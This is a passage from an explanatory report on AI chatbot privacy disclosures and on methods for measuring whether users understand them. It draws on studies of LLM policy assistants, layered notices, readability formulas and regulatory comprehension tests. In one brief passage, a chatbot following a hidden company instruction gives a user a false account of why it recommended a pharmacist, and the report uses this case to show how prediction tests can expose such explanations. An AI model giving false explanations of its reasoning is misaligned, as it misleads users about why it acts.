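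The second version was much more accurate when it answered, with 185 of its 196 answers correct and faithful to the policy, but it declined too often. In 87 cases it was right to decline because the policy did not address the question or was vague. Users can learn from such refusals. When one participant asked who a company's "trusted partners" were, the correct answer was that the policy did not define them. But in another 43 cases, the search missed the relevant passage or the question required reading the whole policy. For instance, the assistant declined to answer a question about security measures although the policy listed firewalls, encryption and access controls. A user could wrongly conclude that the company had disclosed nothing.

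PRISMe's users felt that they understood policies better, but the researchers did not test whether they did. *Empowering Users in Digital Privacy Management through Interactive LLM-Based Agents* (Sun, Zhou and Jiang, 2024) did test comprehension, but with only three questions. It randomly assigned 100 people to read a privacy policy directly or use an assistant based on GPT-4o-mini. Those who used the assistant averaged 2.6 correct answers, compared with 1.8 for those who read the policy directly, and took 5.5 minutes instead of 15.8. The paper's effect sizes for time and trust are well below what its averages imply, so its figures need some caution, but the comprehension result is internally consistent.

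The three questions covered what data the company collected, whom it shared the data with and what rights users had. None asked how long the company kept the data, the assistant's weakest subject. When Sun and colleagues gave the model passages that people had labelled as being about data retention, it put only 16% of them under that heading. It may have filed the rest under another heading, but someone who asked it for everything on retention could still have received a very incomplete list. An assistant can therefore do well on a comprehension test while leaving users uninformed about something the test does not cover.

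Sorting a policy into clauses before explaining it may reduce such gaps. In *Smart Privacy Policy Assistant*, Kalvakuntla, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that this method identified a policy's practices more accurately than asking a model for a plain summary. They also report better user comprehension, but give neither the scores nor the number of people tested.

If assistants can read policies for people, companies might no longer need to keep the policies short. Pałka, Lippi and colleagues (2024), in *No More Trade-Offs. GPT and Fully Informative Privacy Policies*, argue that the law should require complete policies even if few people could read them unaided. They write that the duty to be concise currently gives companies an excuse to leave things out. Requiring complete policies would avoid Nissenbaum's transparency paradox, since an assistant could give readable answers based on the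 full, accurate text.

Pałka and colleagues tested the idea in 2023 with a complete policy for an invented food delivery company. GPT-4 correctly listed everything the company shared with Facebook in all 20 attempts. But when they asked which data the company processed on the basis of consent, and why, it answered fully in only six of 20. GPT-3.5 failed both questions every time. Current models should do better than these older ones. The answer to the consent question was scattered through the whole document, and PRISMe's search for a few passages also handled questions of this kind badly.

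### Questions people do not think to ask

An assistant that only answers questions leaves users responsible for knowing what to ask. Suppose the woman with the headache asks whether the company will delete her chat on request. "Yes, within 30 days" may be correct, but if a model has already trained on the chat, the answer omits the more important fact that deleting the chat won't undo the training. She is unlikely to ask about this, because many people assume it will.

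PRISMe offered three suggested questions at a time. Users who knew more about privacy mostly asked their own questions, but four people with little knowledge or confidence used the suggestions extensively, so what they learned depended largely on which questions the system suggested. Freiberger and colleagues warn that having to think up good questions favours people with higher literacy.

Anik and Bunt (2024), in *Supporting User Critiques of AI Systems via Training Dataset Explanations*, gave 39 people information about the data behind an automated hiring system, either as a story or as questions and answers, and asked them to criticise the system. The format affected what they criticised and how accurate their criticisms were. A written list of questions and answers is easier to use than a blank chat box, because its author has already decided what readers should ask.

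Sun and colleagues' assistant dealt with this by going through the policy's main points before inviting questions. Nurses discussing a medical study with patients can likewise raise a risk the patient hasn't mentioned. A chatbot that waits for questions about its provider's data practices would lose this advantage of conversation.

### Showing detail in stages

Progressive disclosure means showing a little first and more only when the user asks for it or reaches the point where it matters. Anik and Bunt (2026), in *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations*, tested it with 32 people, who read either a summary or a detailed explanation of the data used to train an AI system, shown all at once or in stages.

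People preferred the detailed explanations, although these took more mental effort. Detail also made them trust the system more, believe more strongly that it was fair and feel they understood it better. Showing the information in stages did not effectively reduce the effort, but it made people feel they had learned more. Anik and Bunt conclude that designers should embrace detail instead of minimising it.

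A web page about the project, *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?*, describes the system as a tool for recommending property and reports results that differ from those in the published paper. It says that people preferred the summaries, and that detail shown in stages took no more effort than a summary. The paper is the better source, but the disagreement matters because the page recommends the staged, detailed version based on these results. If the 32 people were divided equally among the four versions, only eight saw each one, which is too few to settle the question.

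The preference for detail also came from people whose task was to assess the system. Someone who wants help with a headache has a different aim, and the privacy experiments suggest that she would probably not open a second layer. The study is better evidence that people who look for detail want it to be complete.

*Explanation Provision Strategies in LLM-based Data Assistants* (Sîrbu, Schelhorn and Gnewuch, 2025) reports another experiment, in which 96 people analysed data with an AI assistant that gave explanations either automatically or on request. Explanations on request reduced avoidable mental effort, and lower effort was associated with more trust and better performance. The link between explanations on request and performance is therefore indirect, and people who never asked for an explanation would have reported less effort simply because they had less to read. Explanations on request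 work well for showing how the assistant calculated a figure, which a user may or may not need, but much less well for disclosing a surprising fact about data, because users can't request something they have no reason to expect.

People also disagree about how much the top layer should contain. In *Who Explains Privacy Policies to Me?*, Freiberger, Dresch and colleagues (2026) put a privacy assistant in a virtual-reality app store, with ten red, yellow or green ratings on top and a chat or talking avatar underneath. Most of the 21 participants were comfortable with technology. Some found ten ratings overwhelming, while others wanted the reasons for each rating, or extracts from the policy, straight away. Three of the ten categories (users' rights, consent and access to sensors) accounted for 53% of what people looked up. A shorter top layer could have covered much of what they wanted to know,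 but usage figures cannot show which of the less-viewed categories would have surprised them.

### What developers tell their models to do

Whether a chatbot volunteers a fact or adjusts its wording to the reader depends partly on its developer's instructions. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's formal framework for how its models should behave. The October 2025 version of the *Model Spec* aims to give users as much autonomy and ability to customise the assistant as safety allows. Some of its rules are fixed, and others are defaults that users or developers can override.

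Those defaults cover honesty, factual accuracy, personality and style, according to *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026). OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* adds that the formatting guidance is meant to make answers clear and usable, and that the model's warm conversational style can change to fit the situation. A user who asks for shorter words is therefore using the system as OpenAI intends. Other companies that build services on the model can also change some defaults, so people may get different depths of explanation from the same model without knowing why.

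The document sets out an intention, which Guo and Wolfe call a "north star", and they introduce tests to measure how closely models follow it. A developer could test a model's self-disclosure in the same way. It could write a specific rule, such as requiring a model asked about deletion to also mention past training, then ask about deletion in a thousand different ways and count how often the model complies.

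### Wrong guesses and softened facts

A model that adjusts its depth without being asked has to guess what users know, often from little more than their writing. A nurse typing between patients might write "headache daily 2 mths, ibuprofen most am, cause?" A patient who has spent the evening reading might use the term "medication-overuse headache" correctly without knowing what it implies for her. Going by writing style, a model could easily give the nurse a beginner's explanation and the patient an expert's.

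PRISMe avoided guessing by letting users choose among three lengths and three levels of complexity. Several users changed the length repeatedly during a single session, which suggests that a guess that suits one of a person's questions may not suit the next. But people have to find settings and know which to choose, so buttons under each answer for "shorter" and "more detail" would be easier to use. A wrong guess also does less harm if it affects only the wording and examples. A patient may struggle with a technical account of where her chats go, but she is worse off if the model treats her as a beginner and leaves out that staff read them.

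Simplifying can also make an unwelcome fact sound harmless. PRISMe's overly reassuring answers often echoed the policies. When a user asked where TikTok would send her data, the answer ended by saying that the data went mainly to TikTok and "trusted partners to operate and improve the app". That sentence is easy to read, and its reassuring wording would not lower its readability score.

In *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, Meske, Brenne and colleagues argue for explanations that adapt to users and tell them why a recommendation makes sense in their situation, instead of how the algorithm reached it. They drew on interviews with six nursing staff and six AI experts, and did not test whether such explanations work. They also ask who is responsible when someone acts on an explanation that is easy to understand but imperfect. For a disclosure about data, the company should be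 responsible, because it controls both the data practice and the model that describes it.

### Who chooses the top layer

PRISMe's developers had no stake in the websites whose policies it rated. But when a chatbot explains its own provider's policy, the provider benefits from training data. It therefore has a reason to open with "we protect your chats with encryption" and mention training only in the second layer, which it could do without saying anything false.

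The Article 29 Working Party's advice limits this freedom by recommending that the top layer include the processing that affects people most and any that could surprise them. A company still has to judge what would surprise its users, and its judgment is more credible if it asks them what they believe before writing the notice and publishes the answers. An independent assistant can also read the full text and tell users what the company left out of the top layer, if the company disclosed it somewhere.

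### A notice in three layers

Suppose a fictional chatbot company has four facts to disclose. It trains future models on chats unless the user switches this off. It keeps chats until the user deletes them and for 30 days afterwards, or for up to two years if its software has flagged them. Its staff may read flagged chats. Deleting a chat does not undo past training.

The first layer appears beside the text box before the user sends her first message, with the switch next to the first sentence:

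> We use your chats to train future AI models unless you turn this off. Deleting a chat will not remove what a model has already learned from it. Our staff may read chats that our safety software flags.

A link below it, "How long we keep chats and who can read them", opens the second layer:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Do you train on my chats? | Yes, unless you turn off "Train on my chats". If you turn it off now, we will stop using your chats, but our models will keep what they have already learned. |
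| How long do you keep my chats? | Until you delete them, and for 30 days after that. We keep flagged chats for up to two years, even if you delete them. |
| Who can read my chats? | Our software flags chats that may involve serious harm or break our rules. Our staff may then read the whole chat, including anything about your health. Turning off training does not prevent this. |
| What happens when I delete a chat? | It disappears from your history at once. We erase our copy within 30 days unless our software has flagged the chat. Models that have already trained on it do not forget it. |

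The third layer is the full policy, with definitions, legal grounds and every recipient of the data. Its paragraph on retention might read:

> "Conversation Content" means the text, images, audio and files you submit and the responses you receive. We retain Conversation Content until you delete it, and erase it from active systems and backups within 30 days of deletion. If our automated systems flag Conversation Content under section 6, we retain it for up to two years from the date of the flag, whether or not you delete it.

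Three of the four facts are on top because each could change what the user does before she types, and learning them afterwards may be too late. The sentence on training comes first because she can act on it immediately, and most of the people Malki and colleagues surveyed did not know they could opt out. The sentence on deletion corrects a common belief that could make her less careful about what she types. Fewer than half of those surveyed had heard that staff might read their chats, and she can't make a staff member forget one, so her only sure protection is to leave out what she wants to keep private.

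Most users are also mistaken about how long companies keep deleted chats, but a 30-day delay would probably not stop many of them from asking about a headache. The retention period therefore goes in the second layer. Someone who feared that a court might demand her chats could reasonably disagree, and if this company kept all deleted chats for five years, the period would belong in the first layer. The two-year exception is harder to place because, although it affects only flagged chats, a user who sees only the first layer may assume that deleting a chat keeps it from staff. The exception comes directly after the rule in the second layer, so users can find it without opening the legal text.

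Even three sentences may put people off reading the notice at all, and only a test on users could show whether they do. The company should also avoid repeating the notice under every answer, because people would learn to ignore it. It could show the notice again when the practice changes, or when someone who has left the training setting on starts writing about her health.

The chatbot's answers should draw on the same text. When the woman asks, "Will you delete this if I want you to?", it can look up the approved wording and reply that the company will erase the chat within 30 days unless its software has flagged it, and that a model may already have learned from the chat. If she asks for simpler words, the chatbot can rewrite the notice. The company can check the rewrite claim by claim, as Google did, but should reject it if any of the four facts is missing, however readable it is.

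## Ways to measure whether a user has understood

A company that has written a three-sentence notice about training, deletion and staff access still needs to check whether its users understand it. It could score the text with a readability formula, ask users how clear they found it, or test their understanding. These methods can give opposite results for the same text, so a company that picks the wrong one may publish the worse version.

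### Readability formulas

The cheapest method needs no readers at all. The Flesch-Kincaid formula estimates the US school grade needed to read a text from just two averages:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The sentence "Deleting a chat will not remove what a model has already learned from it" has 14 words and 20 syllables, so its Flesch-Kincaid grade is 0.39 × 14 + 11.8 × (20/14) − 15.59 = 6.7. If a typing error turned "not" into "now", the sentence would be false, but its grade would still be 6.7. The grade also doesn't depend on word order, layout, whether the text defines its terms, or what the reader already believes.

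Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues (1975), in *Derivation of New Readability Formulas*, based the Flesch-Kincaid grade-level formula on tests of 531 US Navy personnel. The sailors took a standard reading test, then filled in the gaps in training-manual passages with every fifth word removed. A passage counted as ninth-grade reading if half the sailors who read at that level filled at least 35% of its gaps correctly. So even for these sailors, a grade of 9 did not mean that everyone who read at that level would understand the text. The researchers also intended the formula specifically for the Navy, a very different use from assessing privacy notices.

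The Flesch-Kincaid formula is a poor guide even to how easy people find a text. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze, 2025) compared eight readability formulas with readers' ratings of 60 summaries of scientific papers. The correlation was 0.16 for Flesch-Kincaid and 0.37 for the best formula, where 1 would be perfect agreement. One summary used the term "acute respiratory distress syndrome" and explained it as a very serious lung disease. Readers rated that summary 4.05 out of 5 for ease, but most of the formulas put it at college level or above.

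*Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* (2025) reports that simpler measures, such as word length and how common the words are, predicted reading ease better than the widely used readability formulas. It also warns that comprehension tests can miss differences in difficulty. Adults reading in their first language often score about the same on an easy text and a much harder one, perhaps because they put more effort into the harder one. People who are free to stop reading may not make that effort, so a company should record reading time as well as scores.

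### Asking people whether they understood

Clarity ratings, usually on a five- or seven-point scale, measure how well users think they have understood. An experiment in Tanzania shows how far this can differ from their actual understanding.

In *Comparison of Closed-Ended, Open-Ended, and Perceived Informed Consent Comprehension Measures* (2014), MacQueen, Chen and colleagues read 80 women a consent form for an imaginary trial of a pill to prevent HIV, then tested them on 39 points. Half the women, chosen at random, judged statements true or false, and the other half answered open questions in their own words. Afterwards, all of them rated how easy each point was to understand.

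| Average out of 39 | True-or-false group | Own-words group |
|---|---|---|
| Points correct | 32.4 | 23.8 |
| Points rated easy to understand | 34.4 | 33.4 |

The two groups gave almost the same ratings, although one scored far lower than the other. The ratings may have been high partly because the interviewers read out each fact correctly before asking about it, and a fact can sound easy once someone has stated it. Companies that ask "Was this notice clear?" directly under the notice have the same problem. Counting how often users ask a chatbot to clarify doesn't solve this problem, because people who don't notice they have misunderstood don't ask.

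### Multiple-choice and true-or-false questions

Closed questions are quick to score and give everyone the same task, so they work well for comparing two versions of a notice. They test whether people can find and interpret a fact, and they also test memory if people can't look back at the text.

A company should decide whether to test users with the notice in view or from memory based on when they need the fact. A user can reread the sentence about training while the training switch is in front of her. But she has to remember that deletion does not undo training when she types something private three weeks later, so to test that fact, the company should take the notice away and ideally wait a few days before asking.

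Guessing inflates scores on multiple-choice tests. As Applied Clinical Trials' *informed consent reading and understanding are not same* points out, a person who knows nothing will, on average, get 25% of questions right by guessing among four options and 33% among three. If 80% of users choose the right answer from four options, and those who don't know it guess at random, only about 73% know it.

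Guessing may also explain most of the gap between the two groups in Tanzania. On a true-or-false test, someone who knew 26 of the 39 points and guessed the other 13 would get about 32 right, close to the 32.4 averaged by the group that took that test. The women who answered in their own words averaged 23.8, so the two groups may have known about the same amount. This correction is rough because people rarely guess at random. If a wrong option matches a common belief, such as that deleting a chat makes the model forget it, people who don't know the answer may do worse than chance.

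Closed questions can also underestimate how much some people understand. Lindegger, Quayle and colleagues (2012), in *A mixed-methods assessment of understanding (AoU) tool for AIDS vaccine trials*, note that such questions can be difficult for people with little education or experience of taking tests. A company that used only closed questions might mistake these users' trouble with the test for a failure to understand its notice.

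### Applying a disclosure to a case

In *Training trial staff in the use of a mixed method assessment*, Mbogua, Mebrahtu and colleagues (2012) suspected that true-or-false forms mostly measure memory. They describe a tool for HIV vaccine trials that uses true-or-false questions for simple concepts and open-ended scenarios for complex ones. In each scenario, people are asked what would happen in a case that the text does not mention.

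This question tests whether a user has understood the notice in the previous section: "Sam turned training off last week. Today he writes that a friend may be in danger. Could an employee read the chat?" The answer is yes, because the company's software may flag the chat. A user who can recite that staff may read flagged chats would still get it wrong if they thought turning training off prevented this.

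A cynic could answer the first scenario correctly without reading anything, by assuming that companies read everything. The test therefore needs a second scenario with a reassuring answer: "Ana turned training off before her first chat and has never turned it back on. Will the company train future models on what she writes?" The answer is no. Only people who answer both correctly have shown that they can tell the two practices apart.

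Scenarios take longer to read than plain questions, so they cover fewer facts in the same time. A badly written one can also confuse people who understood the notice. A company should therefore save scenarios for rules with exceptions or for facts that people tend to mix up.

### Explaining in one's own words

In teach-back, a method from health care, a nurse asks the patient to explain the information in their own words, corrects any mistakes, and asks again. To use it as a measure, researchers list the points in advance and count how many the person mentions correctly on the first attempt. Unlike in a multiple-choice test, people have to produce the answers themselves, and they sometimes reveal mistaken beliefs that the researchers had not thought of.

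The open questions in MacQueen and colleagues' experiment come close to this, but without the correction and second attempt. The results also show its main weakness, which is that people may know things they don't mention. Women in the own-words group answered one question, with follow-up prompts, about all eight benefits of joining the trial. They mentioned 3.6 benefits on average, while the true-or-false group got 6.6 right. The own-words group did slightly better (2.4 compared with 2.2) on the three points about voluntary participation, each of which had its own question. MacQueen and colleagues add that cultural or gender norms may have made some women reticent.

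Scores in the own-words group ranged from 3 to 38, compared with 23 to 39 in the other group. Some of that spread reflects real differences in understanding that guessing would hide, and some probably reflects how talkative people were. Teach-back is therefore most useful early, with a few dozen people. Their mistakes can then become the wrong options in a multiple-choice test for a larger group.

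### Scoring knowledge and confidence separately

The Quality of Informed Consent questionnaire, or QuIC, measures actual and perceived understanding with two sets of questions. The first has 20 questions on facts that US rules require researchers to tell participants. In the second, participants rate their own understanding of 14 aspects of the trial. Each set is scored from 0 to 100. *Operationalizing and Measuring Informed Choice in Health Care*, an overview of earlier reviews, cites one that classed the QuIC as assessing four of five domains of understanding.

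The questionnaire's developers sent it to people who had recently joined cancer trials in Boston, and 207 replied. Their average knowledge score was 78, and their median rating of their own understanding was 89. The two scales use different units, so this doesn't mean that people overestimated themselves by 11 points. The two measures were only weakly correlated (0.25), so a patient's confidence was little guide to her knowledge. The readability of the consent form was hardly related to knowledge either (0.13).

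A good average score can also hide a serious gap. Seventy per cent of these patients did not recognise that the treatment was unproven, which matters more to the decision than most of the other facts. An AI company should therefore report results for each fact separately, so that good scores on retention periods don't hide poor ones on staff access.

The survey also shows that the questions can be flawed. The developers counted "agree" as the correct response to the statement that trials exist mainly to help future patients, but only 28 of the 61 clinicians who took the test agreed. The clinicians may have shared their patients' misconception, or the "correct" answer may be open to dispute. On two other questions, patients assigned standard treatment seem to have answered about their own treatment rather than the trial as a whole. Trying the questions on a few people first and asking why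 they chose each answer would catch some of these problems.

The QuIC's questions are about medical trials, but a company could easily borrow its design by asking users a factual question and then how sure they are of their answer. Users who are wrong but unsure may look the fact up, while those who are wrong and sure have no reason to. A version of the notice that leaves many users confidently wrong is therefore dangerous, even if users' average score is good.

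### Questions the text cannot answer

All of these tests can miss people who understand everything a disclosure states but then infer something it doesn't state. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues looked for this in 200 British adults, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. Participants saw explanations of a model that used measurements such as glucose and body mass index (BMI) to predict whether someone was at high risk of a disease. For each explanation, they judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to settle only one of them.

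| Explanation | Correct on the statement it settled |
|---|---|
| Chart of how the prediction changes as two measurements vary | 85% |
| Bar chart of how important each measurement is overall | 68% |
| Sentence on what change would have given a low-risk result | 53% |
| The model itself, as a formula or a decision tree | 50% |

People did much worse on the statements that the explanations left open. The best result was 39%, for the sentence about what would have changed the outcome, while choosing at random would have given 33%. Across all eight statements, people chose "cannot infer" an average of 1.9 times, although it was correct four times. For example, many people who saw the chart of two measurements concluded that these were the two most influential, although the chart gave no information about the other five.

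People rated the two charts easiest to understand and scored highest with them on the first kind of statement, but the charts were also among the most misleading on the second kind. A company that tested only what an explanation states would have chosen one of these charts. People who scored well on the first kind also did no better on the second, so neither score can replace the other.

General knowledge may explain some of the mistakes. One statement was that raising a person's BMI and insulin would increase the predicted risk of diabetes. The bar chart did not show this, but many people would believe it without the chart. Each explanation also had its own statements, so some may have been more tempting than others. Neither problem weakens the case for including such questions. A test of a chatbot notice could ask whether the company shows advertisements based on chats, with "the notice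 does not say" as the correct answer. A test of a reasoning summary could ask whether it lists everything that influenced the answer.

### Predicting what the system will do

Someone who understands how a system works should be able to predict what it will do. In 2017, the computer scientists Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed two tests based on this idea. In forward simulation, people see an input and predict the output. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input and its output, and predict how a different input would change the output. The score is the share of correct predictions.

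People can often predict a system's output without any explanation, so a test should measure how much the explanation improves their predictions. In 2020, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal compared people's predictions before and after seeing explanations. They never explained the outputs people were about to predict, since an explanation could give the answer away. They tested five kinds of explanation on text and tables of data, and few clearly helped. Participants' ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones helped.

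A prediction test can expose a false explanation, which questions about the text cannot do. In the earlier example of a hidden company instruction, the chatbot tells the woman that it recommends a pharmacist because she takes ibuprofen most mornings. If the company asks her what the chatbot would recommend to someone with the same headaches who takes no painkillers, she will predict that it won't mention a pharmacist, because she believes the explanation. But when the company runs that conversation many times, the chatbot will keep recommending one.

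A prediction test works badly when users can pass it with common sense. Most people could predict that a chatbot will suggest seeing a doctor about chest pain, so the company needs cases where the system behaves in ways that people don't expect. Because a chatbot's answers vary, the company should ask users what the chatbot usually does. The test also doesn't measure whether users can judge the quality of an answer, since a user could correctly predict that a chatbot will recommend ibuprofen without knowing whether it should.

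### Accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones

The most direct way to measure whether users have understood a disclosure about a system's limits is to observe what they do with its answers. Suppose two users each see 20 answers, 14 right and 6 wrong.

| | First user | Second user |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 14) | 13 | 11 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 6) | 5 | 1 |
| Wrong answers rejected (of 6) | 1 | 5 |
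| Good decisions (of 20) | 13 + 1 = 14 | 11 + 5 = 16 |

The first user accepted 18 answers and the second only 12. The first may well report more trust in the system, and a company that measured trust or acceptance would prefer the disclosure she saw. But the second user made 16 good decisions, while the first made only 14, the same number she would have made by accepting every answer without reading it.

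But the total depends on how often the system is right. If 90 of 100 answers were right, and both users accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, the first would make about 85 good decisions and the second about 79. The first user does better once the system is right more than about 82% of the time. As with the random hedges in Kim and colleagues' experiment, a warning that helps on a test with many wrong answers could therefore do harm in ordinary use.

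The total also counts both kinds of mistake equally. If the woman rejects a right answer about headaches, she might spend a few minutes checking it, but accepting a wrong one could harm her. Even with 90 right answers in 100, the second user would do better overall if accepting a wrong answer were at least twice as bad as rejecting a right one. It is therefore best to report the two acceptance rates separately and state how much weight each kind of mistake gets.

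This measure shows whether people relied on the right answers but not why. A pharmacist might ignore the warning and still reject a wrong dose because she knows the correct one, so the company still needs a comparison group that has not seen the warning.

### Four verdicts on the same summaries

Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, used several of these measures on the same texts. They took 50 scientific abstracts, mostly on medical subjects, each with a plain-language summary written by a person. They had GPT-4 write six more summaries of each abstract, following different instructions. The readers were 150 US crowdworkers without medical training. While they could see the summary, they answered three multiple-choice questions and rated it. After it disappeared, they wrote down what they remembered.

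| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Readability formulas | AI-written summaries easier |
| Readers' ratings | Almost no clear differences |
| Multiple-choice questions, text in view | Human-written summaries understood better |
| Written recall, text removed | No clear difference |

Readability formulas favoured the AI-written summaries, but comprehension tests favoured the human-written ones. Guo and colleagues write in their discussion that recall also favoured the human-written summaries, but their results show no significant difference in recall.

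The recall result may reflect the scoring method more than what people remembered. The researchers counted how many words of each person's account also appeared in the summary. Someone who explained the findings correctly in her own words could therefore score lower than someone who repeated phrases without understanding them.

People who rated a summary more highly also tended to score slightly better on the questions, but this weak link did not show which kind of summary worked better. The results in the table include all 1,346 sets of answers, though only 459 passed a stricter check on attention and time spent. Newer models may write better summaries than GPT-4 did, but their publishers would still need to test readers to find out.

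### Whether AI can grade answers or replace readers

Testing people costs money, and grading answers written in their own words costs more. A company might use a language model to grade the answers, or to take the test in place of people.

Models are better than formulas at judging how easy a text is. Scores from the five models that Cachola and colleagues tested had correlations of 0.45 to 0.56 with readers' ratings, higher than those of any of the eight formulas. These were fairly small open models, so current ones may do better. But the correlations only measure agreement with people's ratings, and in Guo and colleagues' study such ratings did not reflect the difference in comprehension.

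Guo and colleagues also compared ten automatic measures with people's scores on the multiple-choice questions. Only one was clearly related to comprehension. It generates questions from a reference text and checks whether a model can find the answers in the summary. The relationship was weak, about the same as for readers' own ratings.

Such a test can reveal omissions, much like Google's claim-by-claim check of rewrites. But if the model finds a fact, the company learns only that the text contains it. A capable model can interpret "retention", and its reading isn't impaired by boredom or a headache, so it may become a worse substitute for a lay reader as it improves.

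Grading is a more promising use, but neither study tested it. A user might write, "They train on my chats unless I turn it off, and if I delete one, the model loses what it learned from it." Only the first half is right. Counting shared words, as in the recall test, would give credit for both halves. A language model could probably mark the two halves correctly, especially with a list of the required points and the common mistakes.

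Even a fairly good grading model can distort a comparison. Suppose it marks 95% of correct explanations and 20% of incorrect ones as correct. If 70% of users understood one notice and 30% understood another, the measured rates would be 72.5% and 42.5%. This overstates understanding of the worse notice by far more and shrinks the gap from 40 points to 30. The company should have two people mark a random sample without seeing the model's grades, then check both kinds of error for each fact and each language.

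### Which measure suits which disclosure

A company needs to know whether people can apply its data-use rules to their own chats. Scenarios test this best, along with a few questions that the notice does not answer. People should have the notice in view for questions about choices they will make on the settings page, and answer from memory for questions about what they need to know while typing. They should also say how sure they are of each answer. The share of users who must answer correctly is a separate decision.

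To measure whether users understand the system's limits, the test should show them right and wrong answers and record which they accept. The proportion of wrong answers should be about the same as in ordinary use. Errors may then be so rare that the test needs many participants or many answers. The company could instead include extra errors and recalculate the result for the real error rate, as in the example with 90 right answers, but people may become more suspicious when they see errors more often.

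The test for reasoning depends on what the explanation is for. If it is meant to help the woman decide whether to believe the advice about ibuprofen, the company should measure acceptance, as it would for limits. If the company presents the panel as showing how the chatbot reached its answer, it should ask users to predict what would happen if a detail changed, then run the changed conversation and compare. Poor predictions could mean that users misread the explanation or that the explanation was false. To help tell which, the company can ask a few questions about what the explanation states. Users who answer those correctly but still predict badly have probably been misled by the explanation or read too much into it.

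## Pass marks for comprehension, from medicine labels to AI notices

A company that measures how many readers understand its notice must also decide how many are enough. European law on data and AI requires companies to inform people clearly but sets no minimum share of readers who must understand. Medicine regulators do use minimums, and their tests offer a model for AI notices, as well as some examples of what to avoid.

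### Laws that ask for clear wording

Article 12 of the GDPR requires companies to inform people in a "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form", using clear and plain language. In 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered what this means for automated decisions. An Austrian phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had automatically rated her a poor risk. When she asked for an explanation, the agency sent her a score that suggested very good credit and said it had given certain data about her equal weight.

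The court held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied. It ruled out sending her a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither would be concise and intelligible enough. An Austrian court could accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result. The agency could not refuse outright by citing trade secrets. It would have to show the disputed material to a court or data protection authority, which would decide how much she could see.

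The court's reasoning depends on comprehension, because people cannot effectively contest a decision if they don't understand the reasons for it. But the judgment doesn't require anyone to check that people understand those reasons. An explanation the court would accept could still leave many people mistaken, as about half of readers were in Xuan and colleagues' experiment.

The EU's AI Act adds duties specific to AI. In July 2026, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed some of them. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* lists the new dates.

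| Article | What companies must do | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Give organisations that use high-risk AI systems, such as hiring tools, clear instructions | 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| 50 | Let people know when they are dealing with an AI system, and mark AI-generated content | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for machine-readable marking by older systems |
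| 86 | Give people "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in certain high-risk decisions about them | 2 August 2026, apparently unchanged |

Future of Life Institute's *Article 86* gives the original date for Article 86, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* reports that the Omnibus did not change the dates of duties it did not address. However, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the postponement as covering the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which include the rules for classifying a system as high-risk. Lawyers could therefore argue over whether anyone can use Article 86 before December 2027.

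For most chatbot users, Article 50 matters more. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how to comply with it. The Commission approved their content in July but left formal adoption until the translations were ready. The guidelines are not binding, but according to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update*, they should shape how national authorities enforce the rules. Article 50 entitles the woman with the headache to know that she is talking to an AI system, which she already knows, but not how often its answers are wrong.

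None of these four articles sets a share of people who must understand a disclosure, or requires a company to test it on anyone.

### Rules that ask for proof

American rules on medicines also start from general wording. The label on a medicine sold without a prescription must be "likely to be read and understood by the ordinary individual", including people of low comprehension. But the FDA can also require the manufacturer to test the label on consumers. The FDA's *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010), which is guidance and not binding, recommends roughly these steps:

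1. Before the study, the manufacturer lists its communication objectives, the facts or instructions that readers must take from the label. It sets a target for each one that could seriously affect their health. Less critical messages, such as general advice about diet, need no target.
2. It recruits a wide range of people, including a representative share with low literacy. It gives everyone a short reading test, because education is an unreliable guide to literacy.
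3. It asks people to apply the label to cases, such as whether a pregnant woman may take the drug, and to explain their answers. They may look at the label throughout.
4. It calculates the share who answered correctly, with a 95% confidence interval. The label succeeds on an objective only if the lower end of the interval is above the target, and it normally has to succeed on every objective that has one.

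The last step puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer. If the true comprehension rate were exactly at the target, the label would have only about a 2.5% chance of passing. The rule also discourages very small studies, because testing fewer people widens the interval and makes the target harder to meet.

The EU tests the leaflets inside medicine boxes with far fewer people. Since 2005, companies seeking approval for a medicine have had to consult patients about its leaflet. In one method from the European Commission's 2009 guideline, republished by Kosovo's medicines agency AKPPM (2025), an interviewer asks at least 20 people to find facts in the leaflet, explain them in their own words and describe what they would do. The interview usually has 12 to 15 questions. For each question, 90% of people must find the information, and 90% of those must show that they understand it, so 81% must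 do both. The guideline sets this at 16 out of 20 people. A high score on one question can't make up for a low score on another.

The guideline allows other methods and pass marks, but this one is still in use. HALMED, the Croatian regulator, repeats it in its *Instructions on the readability and simplicity testing of the package leaflet* (2026).

A result of 16 out of 20 is weak evidence of 80% comprehension. The 95% confidence interval is 58% to 92%, so under the FDA's rule the result would not meet even a 60% target. The next table shows the chance that at least 16 of 20 randomly chosen people would get a question right.

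| True share of patients who understand | Chance of passing on one question |
|---|---|
| 60% | 5% |
| 70% | 24% |
| 80% | 63% |
| 90% | 96% |

If three in ten patients misunderstood what a leaflet said about a side effect, the leaflet would still pass on that question about a quarter of the time. A good leaflet could also easily fail the whole test. If 90% of patients understood each of 12 facts, and the results for different questions were independent, the leaflet would pass on all 12 only about 59% of the time.

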